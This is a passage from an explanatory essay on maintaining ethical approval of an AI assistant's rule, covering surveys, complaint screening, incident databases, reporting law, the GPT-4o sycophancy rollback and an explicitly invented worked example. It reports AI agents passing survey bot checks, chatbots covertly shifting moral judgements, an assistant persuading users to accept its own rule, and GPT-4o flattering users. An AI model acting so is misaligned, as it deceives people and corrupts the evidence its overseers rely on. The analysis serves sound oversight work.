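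The baseline should come from people who represent the affected groups, not just from current users. In the first month of the 2026 chatbot experiment, before any covert persuasion began, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, possibly because they were getting used to it. A company that surveys only current users could see approval rise for the same reason, or because dissatisfied people had left.

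For broader changes, Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which repeat questions about values across whole societies. These surveys can show, for instance, whether people in a country have come to care more about security, but not whether they object to a particular rule.

ValueMonitor is a tool that traces values in writing about a technology, even where the writers don't name them. A team could use it to check whether articles about AI assistants have begun to discuss loneliness or dependence, which the original argument may not have covered. It can't replace a survey, because people who publish articles aren't representative of people who use the assistant in a crisis. An increase in articles about privacy may also mean that writers value it more, or that they have grown tired of hearing about it. The tool is best used to suggest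 new questions for the next survey.

### Survey respondents who aren't people

AI agents can now fill in online surveys convincingly. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the questions that survey companies use to catch bots and careless respondents. Westwood also found that adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election, each with about 1,600 respondents.

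An approval with a six-point threshold is harder to attack than a close election. If true objection stays at 40%, it would take about 100 fakes among the 1,000 respondents, all objecting, to push the figure to 46%. If true objection has already risen to 43%, about 53 would be enough. Fakes who all approve could also hide a real rise. Fakes interfere with detecting change mostly when their share or their answers differ between surveys. If 5% of respondents are fakes in every survey and they answer the same way each time, they slightly shrink any real shift but can't create one.

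Researchers disagree about whether many fakes are getting through. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than surviving in a managed panel, where a company tracks each respondent's identity, device and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and another used to advise the company. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, but the distinction is fair, and Westwood also says that an attacker would need accounts that the panel then selects.

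A study funded by Prolific supports the sceptics. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text probably not written by a human. At a 13th source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16%. In a trial, Prolific's detection tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

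Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outside researchers test the tool. The trial also covered only five AI systems, and a system built to fool the tool might do better. The study is reasonable evidence that most panels had few AI respondents at the time, but its lead author would not confidently predict even the next couple of months. For a survey that could reopen an approval, the company should recruit people by post or by random telephone number, which Westwood thinks are probably immune to AI respondents.

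### Fraud and organised campaigns

People also cheat on surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in paid survey-taking, where people swap tips on getting into surveys and buy and sell worker accounts. This is a particular problem when a company pays for a sample of people who have been in a crisis, because anyone can claim to have been in one. Recruiting through clinics and charities would make false claims harder but would miss people who never sought help.

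The members of an organised campaign may be real people with sincere objections. If a charity for bereaved families asks its 5,000 supporters to answer the company's open consultation, the result no longer shows what share of the public objects, and the supporters may all repeat one argument from the charity's email. But that argument may be good, and an organisation that has studied the subject for years is more likely to have found it than a random member of the public.

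Only people the company has invited at random should count towards the percentage, so that a campaign can't add respondents. Anyone should be able to submit a reason for the separate deliberation, where an argument has the same weight whether one person sends it or 5,000 do. These rules also apply to any campaign the company organises among its own satisfied customers.

### When the system changes the opinions used to judge it

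An AI assistant talks to many of the people whose opinions the company measures. If it makes them more comfortable with its rule, fewer of them may object even though the rule is no more acceptable than before.

There is some evidence that a chatbot can shift moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale of 1 to 9. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes about each of four acts. The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For another four acts, participants chatted about neutral subjects instead, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

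| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes are large for five minutes of conversation, and they lasted at least two weeks. But the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way when people rate again, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because the ratings in that group started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, but their only evidence is that participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The sample was small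 and young, so the result needs repeating.

The much larger experiment by Velez and colleagues found far less influence in everyday use. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and seven weekly surveys during that period detected no effect. One openly persuasive conversation about the policy moved support by 21 points, measured immediately afterwards.

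The main difference between the experiments seems to be whether people discussed the subject. Participants in Hong Kong talked about each act for five minutes. In the American experiment, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, usually in passing, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. The American participants were also forming a view about a policy rather than rating the morality of an act, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

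If the hypothetical assistant only occasionally made favourable remarks about its own rule, they would probably have little effect on a survey. The greater risk is that users ask, "Will you tell anyone about this?" and get a long, persuasive explanation. If one in ten respondents had had such a conversation, and it lowered objection among them by 21 percentage points, overall objection would fall by about two points. If the survey sampled only people who had confided in the assistant, the fall could be large enough to hide a serious problem.

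People may have good reason to drop their objection even if the assistant changed their minds, for example by accurately explaining that users speak more freely when they know it won't report them. The deliberators therefore need to know what the assistant told people. Velez and colleagues suggest having independent auditors ask a chatbot the same questions over time and look for changes in its answers. Before each survey, the company could commission such an audit of what the assistant says about its own rule. The survey could then ask respondents whether they have discussed the rule with the assistant. If fewer people object only among those who have, and the auditors find that the assistant has stopped mentioning what can go wrong, the drop is no evidence that the rule has become more acceptable.

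## When do complaints and incidents add up to a defeater?

Complaints and incidents count against an approval when they show that a harm is more frequent than the assessors assumed, that the assessors missed a harm, or that a burden falls on a group they claimed to have protected. One well-documented complaint may be enough to show one of these things, but a large number of complaints does not guarantee it.

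Each finding could undermine a different part of the argument, and each requires different evidence. The examples in the table are about the hypothetical AI assistant that tells no one when a user's life seems to be in danger.

| Finding | Example | Part of the argument at risk | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harm is more frequent than assumed | The assistant gives no contacts in one crisis conversation in 50, where the assessors assumed one in 1,000 | The evidence that users receive a usable route to help | A rate |
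| The assessors missed a harm | Controlling partners read users' conversations on shared phones | The claim that the assessors considered every serious harm, and the privacy subclaim | One credible case |
| A burden falls on a protected group | Users who speak little English get contacts they can't use | The subclaim that risks are distributed equitably | A comparison between groups |

A complaint has no effect on the argument unless it reaches the people who maintain the argument. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies and found that existing methods rarely connect signals from a running system to human accountability and compliance evidence. A company could start by having its support staff record which subclaim each type of complaint bears on.

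### Why raw counts mislead

If complaints about an assistant double in a year, the assistant may have become more harmful, more people may be using it, or users may have become more willing to complain. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Growth in use can make a system look worse while it is improving. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users came to them for support. Such failures rose from about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations seeking this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are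 rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and the paper gives only a 59% probability that use grew while the failure rate fell.

An ethical argument should include both the rate and the total number of conversations that went wrong. The lower rate suggests that safeguards improved, but 1.6 million more conversations went wrong, and the people in them have as much reason to object as anyone did in 2024.

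The rate should also be calculated per occasion on which the harm could have happened. Suppose the hypothetical assistant has one million users, 10,000 crisis conversations and 20 complaints about helplines that don't answer. A year later it has four million users, because students have started using it for homework. It still has 10,000 crisis conversations, but 40 complaints. Complaints per user have halved, even though complaints per crisis conversation have doubled.

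Publicity and convenience affect how many people complain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that incidents attract more reports when AI is in the news, and may attract fewer as AI systems become routine. If a company adds a "report a problem" button to every conversation, complaints might triple though nothing else has changed. The team should record the date of any such change and compare only periods in which people could complain in the same way.

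The people who suffer most may never complain. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children and found that none included a child's own account. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone would report.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its scope. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, fewer than 2% would reach the database. A low complaint rate is therefore weak evidence of low harm unless the team also asks people who haven't complained. For instance, a hospital could telephone a random sample of patients after their calls with Dora and ask whether they understood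 the advice.

### A screening test from drug safety

Often nobody knows how many people a harm could have affected. Drug regulators have the same problem, because they receive reports of suspected side effects without reliable figures on how many people took the drug. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) introduces a test that compares reports with other reports, so it does not need those figures. Applying the test to complaints about AI is not established practice.

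A consumer organisation might collect complaints about many AI assistants and sort them by theme. One theme might be that someone else read the user's conversation.

| | Somebody read the conversation | Other themes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical assistant | *a* = 12 | *b* = 388 | 400 |
| Other assistants | *c* = 90 | *d* = 8,910 | 9,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the theme's share of complaints about one system, divided by its share of complaints about the others:

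PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (12/400) / (90/9,000) = 3% / 1% = 3.

The theme's share of complaints is three times as high for this assistant as for the others. To check whether that could be luck, the team calculates how many complaints it would expect if the theme had the same share everywhere. Across all systems, 102 of 9,400 complaints concern the theme, so the team would expect about 4.3 of the assistant's 400 to do so, but 12 do. For each of four cells (complaints with and without the theme, for this assistant and for the others), the team squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. The four results add up to a chi-squared statistic of about 14.

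Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal if there were at least 3 cases, the ratio was at least 2 and chi-squared was at least 4. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the same thresholds among those in common use. It applies Yates's correction, an adjustment for small numbers that lowers chi-squared in this example to 12.5. The complaints meet the thresholds with or without the correction.

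All three conditions are useful. If only 3 of 100 complaints had concerned the theme, the ratio would still be 3, but chi-squared would be 3.9, or 2.2 with the correction, and the result would fail. A team that screens dozens of themes will also see some pass by chance. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which applies this screen to Japanese data on antibiotics, therefore corrects for the number of comparisons.

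### What a high ratio does not prove

The ratio does not measure risk, because it would be the same whether 12 complaints came from the only 12 people affected or from 12 out of 10,000.

The ratio also depends on what else people complain about. Suppose a billing error causes another 400 complaints about the assistant. The 12 are now 1.5% of 800, the ratio drops to 1.5, and the theme fails the screen, although just as many people have had their conversations read. Cutroneo and colleagues call this masking. Conversely, if the company fixes its billing, the ratio rises for every other theme.

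News coverage can increase the number of complaints about a theme. If a newspaper reports that a man read his wife's conversations with this assistant, other users may check their phones and complain. Their complaints may be true, but the ratio would reflect the coverage as well as the fault. Cutroneo and colleagues suggest looking at how the ratio changed over time.

Reports may be common because of who uses the assistant. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, so reports of pancreatitis are common among people who take diabetes drugs, even if the drugs don't cause it. People with controlling partners may likewise choose this assistant because it promises to tell no one, and their partners might have read their conversations with any other assistant too. Such an explanation would help show that a drug didn't cause the harm, but it helps the company less, because an ethical argument has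 to show that the rule is acceptable for the people who actually use the assistant.

Comparing the assistant only with others that people use for emotional support would make the users more alike, but it could hide a fault that all these products share. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check. Even a comparison with the whole database would miss a fault common to every assistant, because the ratio would be about 1.

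Most signals are not new hazards. Evans and colleagues tested their method on 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals. Known reactions accounted for 70%, the patients' underlying disease probably explained another 13%, and the other 17% needed further evaluation. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that estimated that more than 66% of published analyses over-interpreted their results.

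Because the screen produces so many false alarms, passing it should open a review, not automatically add a defeater. Someone then has to read the 12 complaints. Little evidence remains if eight of them repeat the same social media post. But if ten users independently describe notifications displaying their messages on a locked screen, the team should attach a defeater to the subclaim that users can confide in the assistant without other people finding out.

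### Does the burden fall on one group?

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, test whether a group files more than its share of reports by dividing its share of reports by its share of users. To infer harm, they also need an assumption about how readily the group reports. Suppose its share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and it files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average. Its risk of harm is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

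The same arithmetic shows how underreporting can hide an injustice. Patients who speak little English might receive 10% of Dora's calls but file only 8% of the complaints, which would suggest that they do slightly better than average. But if they file only half as many complaints per harm as patients overall, because the complaint form is in English, their risk is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 times the average. The hospital can't learn their reporting rate from the complaints, so it has to find out separately, for example by interviewing patients through an interpreter.

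Dai and colleagues tried their method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. It would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and late April 2021, depending on the version of the test. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. The test allows for repeated checking, so a team can run it after every report. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and they could estimate each group's size from vaccination figures. A company that doesn't record its users' first language has no such figures for language groups, and collecting them raises privacy questions.

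### When one incident is enough

One incident can refute a claim that something never happens. If the company claims that the assistant tells no one, a single confirmed message to a user's mother disproves the claim. One incident can also reveal a harm missing from the assessors' list.

A single incident is weaker evidence against a claim about frequency. Suppose the assessors accepted that the assistant would give dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. One case in the first two million conversations would be no surprise, but if it came in the first 10,000, the estimate would probably be too low, because there was only a 1% chance of that if the estimate was right.

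It also matters how clearly the system caused the harm. Drug regulators keep lists of "designated medical events", which are rare, serious and usually caused by a drug, so even a few reports are strong evidence. A few reports of heart attacks are weaker evidence because many people have them anyway. Suicide, too, happens for many reasons. If the assistant has two million users and 10 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 200 of its users would die that way in a year, and some would have talked to it that week even if it had no effect on anyone. A death soon after a conversation is therefore a reason to read the transcript, which may show that the assistant did what it should or that it discouraged the user from seeking help.

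A team could write its own list of designated events in advance. For this assistant, the list might include describing a method of suicide, discouraging a user from calling for help, and revealing a confidence. One authentic transcript of any of these would be enough to activate a defeater, so the team would not need to calculate a rate.

The consequences of one incident depend partly on who controls the system. Abraham and colleagues recount that Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after one of its cars killed someone in 2018. No company could do the same for deepfake tools, because anonymous users had already copied the software thousands of times.

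### Where the incident data come from

The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Volunteers submit mainly news articles to the database, and human editors review them. The OECD monitor uses language models to sort news stories. In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) in the monitor.

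These totals are a poor measure of how common a harm is. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it may list one event several times if coverage lasts longer. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained, compared with their estimate of 4 million conversations that had gone wrong.

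Press coverage doesn't reliably follow the trend in incidents either. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of collisions with the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database and found a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Other collections have related gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes and that it seldom includes safeguards that work. A team can still use these databases to look for harms that its own argument missed. The European Commission used the OECD's data this way when it identified the gap in the law on nudification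 apps.

Mandatory reporting should eventually produce better data. Article 73 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. A recruitment system that unlawfully discriminates may therefore be reportable even if nobody is physically hurt. Under the Act, some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties need to report only the fundamental-rights breaches.

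Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unlikely to produce many reports soon. The high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027 and later, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so have the rules on which systems count as high-risk. When the timeline appeared, the Commission had not yet published its final guidance on reporting. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under a separate duty. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports.

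US state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 covers only a handful of frontier AI developers, as will New York's RAISE Act from 2027. Both concern catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires the reports to be made public. Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with an AI-specific reporting duty as of May 2026, though they evidently excluded rules for a single industry, such as California's for self-driving cars.

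None of these general duties would reliably capture complaints about the hypothetical assistant. The Commission has found that most self-help chatbots do not fit any listed high-risk use, and an unanswered helpline is not a catastrophe as the state laws define it. The company will have to rely mainly on its own records, and outsiders will see little of them unless the company publishes them or they are disclosed in a lawsuit.

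### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

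Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test against the existing version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it at that stage, although its Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

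The satisfaction data was biased toward agreeable answers. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this probably contributed to the problem because users sometimes prefer such answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating. Users have little reason to press thumbs-down when the model has just confirmed their mistaken belief. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

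The release finished on Friday 25 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

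User reports evidently contributed to the rollback, but OpenAI has not said how many it received or how much weight it gave them relative to its internal data, so the episode does not support any particular complaint threshold. It is good evidence that the content of complaints can reveal a harm that satisfaction scores miss. The episode was also not a lapse in the strict sense, because OpenAI had changed the model and the approval of that update was mistaken from the start.

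OpenAI then changed its release criteria, saying that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

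In an assurance argument, the testers' unease could have been an ordinary defeater, namely that the model's behaviour had changed in a way OpenAI's tests did not measure. Until OpenAI resolved that doubt, the claim that the update was acceptable would have been unsupported, however much users liked it. OpenAI could have investigated with little effort, for example by presenting the model with a few hundred reckless plans and counting how often it approved. Such a check would have been useful because "slightly off" is vague, and testers may well say the same about many harmless updates.

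## What would the full argument look like for one rule of an AI assistant?

The case for the hypothetical assistant begins with a top claim that names the system, the users, the place and a review date:

> In State A, until 10 January 2028, if an adult user's life seems to be in danger, it is ethically acceptable for version 4 of the assistant to urge them to seek help, give them contacts for people and services that can provide it, and tell no one else.

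State A and every date, figure and event in this example are invented. Porter and colleagues called for worked examples of PRAISE to find out how well the pattern works in detail. An invented example can show how the parts fit together, but it can't show that the rule is acceptable, because nobody has asked real users, families or helpline workers.

The wording limits what the company has to defend. Retraining the assistant replaces version 4, so the company must check the argument again before release. Children need a separate argument because their parents have a stronger claim to know.

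The review date follows a recommendation in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers never intended. They wanted developers to state and justify how long such an argument is valid, and to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The argument also didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to write their own definition before they could assess the claim. The assistant's team should therefore define its terms in numbers where it can.

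### The subclaims

The top claim rests on four subclaims:

- **Lawful:** Following the rule is lawful in State A.
- **Heard:** Every affected group has had a hearing, and every objection it raised has a good answer.
- **Harms:** Harms stay within the range the assessors assumed. The assistant fails to give contacts in at most one crisis conversation in 1,000, gives dangerous advice in at most one conversation in a million, and refers users to helplines that miss at most one call in ten. Other people do not find out what users confide.
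- **Fair:** Benefits and burdens are fairly shared, and users know in advance that the assistant will alert no one.

The full argument keeps the privacy, help and notice claims from the earlier, smaller version. Privacy and help now support Harms, and notice supports Fair, because a burden is easier to justify if people accept it knowingly.

Heard covers only objections that somebody raised. Wording it as "nobody affected has a reasonable objection" would assume the argument's conclusion, because that is how PRAISE defines an acceptable use. The side claim therefore has to state that if all four subclaims are true, nobody affected could reasonably reject the rule.

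The evidence for Fair includes a table of who gains and who bears what:

| Group | Benefit | Burden | What the company offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in danger | They can speak openly and get contacts | Nobody steps in if they don't use them | Plain notice and tested contacts |
| Their families | A relative may seek help sooner | They may lose someone whom an alert would have saved | Money for bereavement support |
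| Helpline staff | People call before a crisis gets worse | More calls, and possible blame when one ends badly | Money for extra night staff |
| Other helpline callers | None | Longer waits | The same extra staff |

The last two groups are easy to forget. Like Dora's clinicians, helpline staff could become what Kaas and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely control. The staff may never have agreed to be listed as contacts for the assistant.

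Kaas and colleagues also noticed that the system could affect people who never use it. In one pathway, the average wait for follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four, so patients who couldn't take Dora's calls might still have benefited. The assistant could have the opposite effect by sending helplines more callers than they can handle. Other callers would then face risk without any benefit, which PRAISE rules out, so the extra staff would have to prevent any increase in waits. The offer to families is the weakest entry in the table, and most of a real hearing would probably be about it.

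### Six monitored defeaters

The table lists the doubts that the team will keep under watch. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Doubt | Points to | Type | Signal and source | Threshold | Who reads it, and how often | Effect of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the rule is not lawful in State A | Lawful | Exact | Legislation: official register and a bill tracker | A law against the rule passes, then applies | Company lawyer, every Friday | Passage opens a review; on the date of application, Lawful becomes false |
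| The regulator no longer shares the company's reading of the law | The step from legal advice to Lawful | Ordinary | Guidance: regulator's website | Any change to a passage the advice cites | Company lawyer, monthly | Active at once; Lawful is unsupported |
| Helpline staff are liable for users the assistant sends them | Fair | Ordinary | Court rulings: a law firm's digest | One judgment that is in force | Outside lawyer, monthly | Active at once; Fair is unsupported |
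| People have a good objection that the hearings missed | Heard | Ordinary | Public opinion: survey of 1,000 people, plus 400 from each affected group | Objection up 6 points overall, or 10 in one group | Independent pollster, every three months | Opens a deliberation; active only if that produces a good reason |
| Other people are reading users' conversations | Privacy, under Harms | Ordinary | Complaints: a consumer organisation's records | Ratio of at least 2, with at least 3 cases and chi-squared of at least 4 | Support manager, every three months | Someone reads the complaints; active if several are credible and independent |
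| The helplines often fail to answer | Help, under Harms | Ordinary | Incidents: 20 test calls a week | 4 unanswered calls in a week | Test team, weekly | Active at once; Help and Harms are unsupported |

Several rows have two stages because a new bill, a swing in opinion or a cluster of complaints is at first only a reason to look closer. Bills are especially common. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced across US states in 2026. The organisation updates the tracker on Thursdays, so the lawyer reads it on Fridays.

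Only the doubt about lawfulness is exact. Bloomfield and colleagues specify that an exact defeater must point to a claim with no argument beneath it, because otherwise their software ignores that argument. If the team attached this doubt on the first day and refuted it, Lawful would be true only because the lawyer had found no law against the rule, and the software would ignore the fuller legal opinion. It is better to keep the doubt in the table and attach it only when a law takes effect.

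### One doubt on a card

A table row is too short to explain to someone who joins the team two years later why anyone worried about this. *Defeater Cards* offers a longer format, with 16 documentation criteria that Gohar and colleagues group under five themes: where a doubt came from, whether outsiders can audit the work, why the doubt matters and how far it extends, how good the remedy is, and what people argued on each side. The twelfth criterion, which covers monitoring and what should prompt a new evaluation, is the most relevant to lapses.

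The card has a block of metadata followed by six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. Here is a card for the doubt about confidentiality as it might look on the day of approval, with illustrative entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Number 5; tag "confidentiality"; contextual; version 1; 10 January 2027; refuted for now, under watch |
| What? | Other people are reading users' conversations. The doubt points to Privacy, and so affects Harms and the top claim. A domestic abuse charity raised it at a hearing. |
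| Why? | Users give up the chance of an alert in exchange for privacy. Without privacy, they get nothing in return. The team assumes that most people who discover a leak can safely complain. Severity is high for anyone with a controlling partner. |
| Who? | A privacy engineer, the support manager and an adviser from the charity. Software sorts complaints by theme. |
| When? | At any time after release. Triggers: the complaint screen, or one confirmed leak from the company's servers. |
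| Where? | Notifications, chat history and shared devices, for adults in State A. |
| How? | The assistant hides message previews by default, and 50 test phones showed none. The support manager next runs the screen on 10 April. Limitation: people under a partner's surveillance may not dare to complain. Residual risk: anyone with the passcode can read everything. |
| Comments | The adviser wanted chat history off by default. The team left it on so that users could find the contacts again. The adviser still disagrees. |

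Gohar and colleagues suggest three statuses for a doubt: open, mitigated and residual. None fits a doubt that this quarter's readings rule out but that may return next quarter, so the example adds a fourth. The comments matter because a later reviewer may decide that the adviser was right.

One of the paper's examples shows how easily a team can neglect the twelfth criterion. It describes an unresolved doubt about a drone whose sensors sometimes disagree about nearby aircraft. The card's "Monitoring & Mitigation" field contains proposed limits on the camera's angle to the sun, but no threshold or date for reviewing the problem and no person responsible for doing so. A team that adopts the format should treat monitoring and mitigation as separate fields.

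The cards take time to write. Gohar and colleagues recommend starting with systems that change over time and that one team builds and another maintains. An ethical approval that is still in force after its assessors have left is similar, because other people have to maintain it.

### A year of invented events

Suppose the company also operates in State B, where the case is identical except for the law. The table gives the status of each claim after each event. For State B, it shows only Lawful and the top claim.

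| Event | Lawful (A) | Heard (A) | Harms (A) | Fair (A) | Top claim (A) | Lawful (B) | Top claim (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January: approval | True | True | True | True | True | True | True |
| 9 February: a legislator introduces a bill in State B | True | True | True | True | True | True | True |
| 1 June: the new statute applies in State B | True | True | True | True | True | False | Unsupported |
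| 5 July: objection in State A is up six points | True | True | True | True | True | False | Unsupported |
| 16 August: deliberators find that users expect an alert | True | True | True | Unsupported | Unsupported | False | Unsupported |
| 20 September: tests show that a new notice works | True | True | True | True | True | False | Unsupported |
| 10 October: a complaint theme reaches a ratio of 3 | True | True | True | True | True | False | Unsupported |
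| 14 October: the complaints look credible | True | True | Unsupported | True | Unsupported | False | Unsupported |
| 18 November: an inquiry refutes the doubt | True | True | True | True | True | False | Unsupported |
| 10 January: scheduled review | True | Unsupported | True | True | Unsupported | False | Unsupported |

State B's law requires AI assistants to refer users in danger to a crisis service by passing on the users' details. Real laws also use the word "referral", so the lawyer has to read the text closely. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a page on an app maker's website, counts twelve companion-chatbot laws in eleven US states that require crisis referrals. The assistant's rule would comply with a law that only required it to give users a crisis number, but not with a duty to pass on their details.

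Kelly and McDermid suggest that when an argument loses support, the team should ask whether it can weaken the claim, restrict the claim's context or find more evidence. More evidence will not make the old rule lawful in State B. The company could restrict the context by withdrawing from the state, but users there would lose the assistant's help. The company instead decides to make the referrals in State B and tell users about them. This is a different rule, so it needs new hearings and a new case, and the old claim for State B remains unsupported.

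Kelly and McDermid also warn that changes can have knock-on effects, and that some important changes look innocuous at first. In this example, news reports about State B's law lead people in State A to think that their assistant will send help too. Some users in danger wait for a call instead of ringing a helpline. In the survey, objection to the rule rises from 40% to 46%. The deliberators discover the misunderstanding when they read respondents' comments and talk to users.

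The company has not changed its notice, but many users no longer know that the assistant will alert no one. The team attaches a defeater to the notice claim, and Fair loses its support. In September the company starts displaying a plain warning at the start of every crisis conversation, and tests show that users understand it. The lawyer's weekly search would never have revealed this problem, because no law in State A had changed. The survey revealed it 11 weeks after the date the statute applied.

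*The false alarm.* In October, 12 of 400 complaints are about somebody else reading the user's conversation, three times the share for other assistants. Ten of them describe messages on locked screens, in different words and with different screenshots, so the team activates the confidentiality doubt. Its engineers can't reproduce the fault, and after five weeks they find that the screenshots came from an imitation app with a similar name. The doubt is false, so Harms and the top claim are true again.

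The team was right to activate the defeater on the evidence it had in October. The team keeps the refuted defeater as commentary, so the next person who sees similar complaints will know to check which app they came from.

The table has no row for 12 August because nobody at the company noticed that a university had published a trial that day. The trial tested an optional feature in another company's assistant that lets users name a trusted person for the assistant to alert in an emergency. Users with the feature confided just as freely as those without it, and they reached help sooner.

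At the hearings, bereaved families had asked for this option, and the company answered that any chance of an alert would stop people from confiding. The trial undermined that answer, so Heard lost its support in August, and the team was wrong each time it marked the top claim as true in the autumn. The team found the trial only at the scheduled review in January, because nothing had prompted an earlier review. No law, guidance or ruling had changed, the pollster asked about the rule but not about alternatives, users had nothing new to complain about, and the helplines were answering. ChatGPT already has a feature of this kind, so a real team would have to address the alternative on the first day.

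### Changes that nobody listed

*Defeater Cards*, by Gohar and colleagues, criticises systems for continuous assurance because they need triggers fixed in advance and can't handle changes in context. The paper relies on *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima of 26 approaches to keeping safety cases up to date, published between 2000 and 2020. None dealt with a change to a contextual assumption, so an engineer had to check by hand everything that depended on it. Fifteen identified only the parts of the argument that a change affected directly. Most also flagged parts that were still sound.

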